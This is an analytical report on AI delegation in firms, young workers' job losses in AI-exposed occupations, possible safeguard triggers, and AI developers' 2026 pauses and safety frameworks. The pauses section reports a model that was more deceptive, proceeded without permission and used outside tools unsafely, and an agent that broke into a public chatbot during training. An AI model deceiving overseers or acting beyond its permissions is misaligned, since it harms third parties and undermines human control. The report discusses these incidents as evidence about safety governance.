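Sceptics can take some comfort from the time agents spend waiting for people. In Restrepo's terms, human judgment is bottleneck work at Anthropic, and production would slow sharply if employees stopped giving it. But if agents never had to wait, a session could in principle finish in a fifth of the time. A firm in a race therefore has a strong reason to let agents ask less often wherever it thinks the risk is acceptable, and the index suggests that Anthropic is already doing so for some tasks.

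So far, delegation has not shrunk Anthropic's workforce. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, based on the company's share filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, yet the workforce had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. Since April, Claude's internal work, priced at what customers would pay, has been worth more each month than the company spends on staff, excluding pay in shares. Revenue grew much faster than the workforce, to 86 times its late-2024 level. Each dollar Anthropic earns therefore depends on much less human work, though its employees may have as much influence as ever over what the company does.

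METR's outside investigation of Anthropic's research also suggests that people still matter to the work. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine report in Diario Popular, says METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and saw signs that the models' autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

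Much of this evidence comes from the company itself, and earlier evidence of that kind has been poor. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February Risk Report, saying the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Records of completed work are better evidence than employees' impressions, but outsiders have not been able to repeat the ratings.

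### Delegation in other organisations

Far less is known about AI use in banks and ministries than in AI companies, which are unusual workplaces. Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular analysis of how people use Claude, separates automated use, in which Claude does a task with little discussion, from collaborative use. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated in an earlier edition. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that just over half of conversations in its consumer app were collaborative. Businesses therefore seem to hand over whole tasks more often than individuals do.

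However, an automated request is not necessarily a delegated decision. A bank might have Claude summarise an application for an officer to decide on, or it might let Claude's recommendation stand. Both would appear in Anthropic's data as one automated request. The tasks seem to be getting larger. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings. The estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over that period.

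The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of businesses every two weeks and asks whether they use AI. The share using it rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. The Bureau later widened the question, so the newer, higher figures are not directly comparable. The survey is independent of AI companies and covers the whole economy, but it counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements the same as a lender that lets software approve every loan.

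None of these sources records how often people override an AI system's recommendation, one of the warning signs that Boudreaux suggested. The users who rarely pushed back in *Who's in Charge?* were mostly asking for personal advice, and nothing shows that loan officers or judges behave the same way.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Evidence on jobs is much richer. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in the sample each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could take over or speed up.

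They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

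The gap had been 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Employers mostly created it by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed. Base salaries hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to replace their own work, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to assist them. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

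The graduate unemployment rate could stay steady despite such a gap. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a less exposed field or go back to university, and in either case would not count as unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%.

Anthropic's October study found a similar pattern in its own hiring. iXBT reports that beginners fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The company says independence and judgment matter more when it hires. But the company was also growing fast and changing its structure, so the study cannot isolate AI's effect.

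### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and other economists have offered several rival explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that after the first version of their paper came out in August 2025, economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed before the adjustment, and by 17.8 points after it. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of what happened to office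 jobs.

Remote work is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. Firms may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them, and AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do at home. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They also repeated the other team's method as closely as they could and still found that exposure predicted fewer young hires.

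Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and judged seniority by role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged it by age. Payroll records are more reliable on who has a job. Exposed young workers also lost ground in occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which remote work does not easily explain. AI and remote work may still interact, since firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later.

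Of the three controls, the share of graduates in each occupation made the biggest difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for it, the gap halved to 9.1 points and was only weakly significant. With all three controls together, the gap was 8.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, in which case AI explains less of the gap. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

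The timing counts against any simple explanation. Young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to others early in the pandemic and had lost them again by November 2022, before AI could have had much effect. The decline then continued for more than three years, to about 17 points below the pre-pandemic level, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond ADP's clients, which are larger than typical firms and have more exposed jobs. In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, which was not clearly different from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services and differed most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have moved to firms outside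 the sample. The Brookings Institution describes research on AI and the labour market as still at a very early stage.

### What the job figures imply for influence

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of excessive automation depends on how much spending firms lose when they replace workers. So far that loss appears small. Pay has held up, few employers have dismissed people because of AI, and most young workers have found jobs elsewhere. The harmful race in their model may still happen, but this evidence does not show it yet. The evidence is also compatible with Davidson's view that people will have plenty of warning.

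A gap in hiring beginners may reduce human influence more in later years than it does now. Beginners check routine work while they learn, and some become the people who can tell when a system is wrong. If a bank hired no loan officers under 30 for ten years, its experienced staff could still supervise every decision, and the bank could truthfully say so. When those staff retired, nobody at the bank could take the work back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers in jobs that depend on practical know-how are doing relatively well, so this loss could go unnoticed in total employment figures for years.

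Job counts also cannot show whether the people who remain do bottleneck work, and so could still hold up production by striking.

### Whether these measures could trigger a safeguard

A developer that wanted to extend its framework would need a figure it could calculate promptly and connect to its own conduct. The available data series vary widely in how well they meet these two requirements.

| Series | Who could compute it | How early it would warn | One developer's share |
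|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases in conversations | Each developer, from its own records | Within weeks, for harm to individual users | Known, because each developer studies its own model |
| Share of work that AI leads | The organisation doing the work | Within about a month, before jobs necessarily change | Known if the organisation records which model it uses |
| Share of firms using AI | The Census Bureau | Early, but long before use becomes dependence | Unknown unless the survey asks about suppliers |
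| Employment gap for young workers | Stanford researchers with ADP | About six weeks after the data, but years after the change begins | Requires usage figures from all developers |

Conversation ratings would be the simplest trigger to operate. A random sample of 1.5 million conversations should contain about 1,140 with severe potential for reality distortion, so chance alone would move the count by only about 6% in either direction. A developer could commit to investigating whenever the rate rose by a fifth, and could retrain the model if the rise proved real. It would have to keep the rating method fixed, or rate old and new samples with the same model, because a stricter rater could raise the rate even if the conversations had not changed. The researchers published their prompts, so rivals and auditors could apply the same ratings. One weakness is that the developer would have a commercial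 interest in not acting, because users rated these conversations more favourably than average. The trigger would also detect only harm that users suffer in conversation, and would miss nearly everything that happened at the bank.

Any organisation with good records could use an index like Anthropic's automation index. A bank could rate its loan decisions on the same scale, and in the earlier example it would have seen AI's share of decisions rise from 10% to 50%. It is less clear how early the index would warn of a problem. Anthropic announced in November that its research threshold had been met, about two months after publishing the index. A trigger at 10% would have gone off between February and August. But METR's estimate of faster progress starts in October 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of the work the following February. Close collaboration between people and AI may speed up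 research before AI leads much of it, so the index could give a late warning of faster research but still give an early warning of the loss of human involvement.

Someone outside the company would need to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could rate a sample of the same records by hand. Other developers would have to use the same definitions before anyone could add their figures together.

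One advantage of the job figures is that developers do not produce them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* presents some groups of workers as a leading indicator for the wider economy, and its underlying results are updated monthly. But the first warning came nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and whether a threshold was crossed would depend heavily on the method. In July 2025 the gap was 13% by the calculation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first highlighted, which adjusted for changes at individual firms, and 15% by their present one, so a 14% threshold would have been crossed only under the present method. A rule triggered by any ten-point fall would have given a false alarm in 2022, when the pandemic boom in exposed jobs ended.

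Separating out one developer's share would be even harder. In software, that share is partly visible because Claude Code labels its contributions by default, but loan approvals carry no such label. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the tool accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a developer supplied 30% of the AI that exposed occupations use, and AI caused the whole employment gap, the developer's proportional share of the gap would be about 5.4 points without the education control and 2.7 with it. Its share could be lower if AI caused only part of the gap.

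Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot narrow this range by comparing firms that use different models, because ADP removes the firms' identities. The Census Bureau is better placed to do so because it already asks businesses about AI and holds government records of employment by age and industry. If it also asked which company supplied the AI and which decisions people still reviewed, it could publish each developer's share of use in a sector and show whether hiring fell faster at firms that had stopped reviewing decisions.

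## Evidence on whether one developer can hold out against competition

A trigger based on any of these measures would help only if the developer that set it off were willing to hold back while its rivals carried on. The pressure that makes the careful lender drop human review also acts on AI developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for it in their frameworks. Yet in 2026 both companies delayed or withheld models at some disadvantage to themselves.

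### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy dropped that language. Anthropic now argues that the danger to society depends on what many developers do. It says that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

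Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended. Governments also moved slowly, and it looked impossible for one company to achieve the strictest safeguards. For example, a RAND report concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers.

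This is why the policy now has separate columns for Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most on security. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to stop theft by well-resourced attackers, including leading states. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, but it does not promise to reach that level of security.

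The argument against pausing alone assumes that a less careful developer would take the lead. Any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument. Mowshowitz had already objected to this reasoning in January in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where he criticised Amodei for ruling out most stronger measures on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. He took this as a commitment to racing.

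A pause might also change what rivals do. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue in GovAI's assessment that pausing would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and could have prompted the collective action Anthropic wants. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report while still justifying a release would have less effect.

Williams and Freund were less concerned than others about the change. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and the pledge had always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others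 did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals. On balance, they prefer the new policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not honor. A company that retained the pledge and relied on the escape clause would have a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it was not. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

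### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its rivals. In the first two, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
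| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

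Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in November 2026. The first situation seems unlikely to apply for long, since Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so a single secretive competitor would rule it out.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to any delay in the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and some have weak or unknown safeguards. This is also when competitive pressure is strongest. However, the policy, as clarified in April, says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

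### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework works more like Anthropic's old policy. It sets required safeguards, which OpenAI may lower if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

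OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change by the start of December 2026. The requirement to stay more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it compares OpenAI with only one rival. If that rival blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from blocking 99% to blocking 60% and still be more protective.

The limit on overall risk might prevent this, depending on what attackers do. If they would use the least protected model anyway, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. But if the rival then repaired its safeguards, OpenAI's model would become the easier target. The clause does not specify when OpenAI would have to restore its safeguards.

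### How total risk can rise while everyone complies

Invented numbers can illustrate the wider problem. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year, and every developer's policy allows a release that raises the existing risk by up to a tenth. The first release could take the risk to 1.1%. The next developer compares its model with that new level, so it may take the risk to 1.21%. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk is about 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty, even though every developer has kept to its policy and can truthfully report that it added little.

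Much of the increase comes from moving the baseline. If each developer had to compare its model with the original 1%, it could add only 0.1 percentage points, and twenty releases would bring the risk to 3%. The risk would still rise with every release, but more slowly. A ceiling on the total would stop the rise. With a ceiling of 1.5%, the fifth release under the original rule would not be allowed, because it would take the risk to 1.61%. Its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or wait.

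No developer has a rule this crude. OpenAI could interpret "meaningfully" more strictly, and better safeguards could reduce total risk. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms might let the public learn that total risk was rising. But neither company's policy caps risk across the industry, and OpenAI's clause applies only to the three capabilities it tracks, so it would not cover delegating loan decisions or laying off workers.

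### What prompted the pauses of 2026

Despite these clauses, both companies held work back in 2026, OpenAI more than once.

| When | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Cyber capability |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment, and its largest planned frontier run | Cyber capability and the Hugging Face breach |
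| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security incidents |
| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Security of model weights and alignment, with no specific incident |

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its framework's rule on halting development of Critical models gave it reason to act. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical on 1 September, apparently before a new framework was in place. Outsiders therefore could not check the company's decisions against an updated public standard.

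InfoCom, relaying a report by TechCrunch, links the September pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. ABC Color's *OpenAI no lanzará su nuevo modelo de IA por problemas de seguridad* (2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it is difficult to keep a model within its instructions without making it give up at the first obstacle. This is strong evidence that a developer will withhold a nearly finished product over its behaviour.

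No developer gave a structural reason for holding a model back, such as customers delegating too much or young workers losing out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but the delay he announced in November was for security and alignment.

The closest example is a waiting period adopted by Anthropic, which does not let a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models for 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delay gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, so it limits how fast one organisation delegates its work. But its purpose is to keep AI development under human control, and it does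 not restrict customers. A bank could still hand over its loan decisions to the model on the day it went on sale.

This difference may reflect who suffers when something goes wrong. An agent that breaks into another company's servers brings its developer investigators and bad publicity, whereas a model that banks rely on brings in revenue. The pauses therefore show that developers will make some sacrifices to prevent harms that could also hurt them. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would turn away trustworthy customers for the sake of society.

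### What holding back cost

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a task requires. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would be able to do about a sixth less of the monitored work than a rival that skips monitoring.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

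Investors did not seem to object when Anthropic delayed training its latest model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and many things move a share price, so one day's rise is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost. The rise does count against the idea that investors punish any sign of restraint.

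The pauses of known length were also short. OpenAI stopped its deployment-focused training for two weeks, and Anthropic planned a six-week delay, which it has said it will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A developer can plausibly fix a security weakness in that time and then catch up, but limiting society's reliance on AI would mean holding back for years, with no single fix to complete and no obvious date to resume.

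### Calls to slow down together

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, before the largest of these pauses. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that industry and democratic governments coordinate the pace of development, and that they then seek agreements with authoritarian states. In a post quoted in *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026), he argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

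Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that evaluators let others check what a company does but do not slow it down. Amodei acknowledged that the second step was legally difficult, because competitors would need an antitrust exemption to discuss limits. Downes (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes a remark giving Anthropic's view at the time, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Eleven weeks after the essay, the company nevertheless announced a delay of its own.

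Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also accept independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

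Altman's promise is still some evidence for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff, customers and reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. Other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also imitated Anthropic's first framework within months. But Amodei admits that while a leading company has more influence over the others, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

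Frameworks and evaluators are fairly easy to copy, while a delay gives rivals an advantage unless they match it. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, and it is too early to know whether rivals will do the same. According to Asianet Newsable, Amodei thinks voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough, and he wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future ones. Critics suspect that such rules would protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but does not address how to align the officials who would control it.

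OpenAI has come to a similar view. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for international standards with common measurements and incident reporting. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers on 22 November to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring they would need at each threshold. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

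Anthropic would need the same information to know whether its competitors had strong safety measures. Embedded evaluators could help provide it. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the voluntary White House accord encourages similar arrangements elsewhere. If METR's staff worked inside several companies, they could report whether each company's safeguards were as strong as it claimed, without revealing how the safeguards worked. Each company would then have more reason to hold back, because it could see that the others were doing so. The repeated bargain Davidson expects between leaders depends on their being able to see this.

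Such reports would have to cover every serious competitor, including any that refused to admit evaluators. OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI published because they come from the company's internal code. A rival deciding whether to slow down based on those figures would have to trust them.
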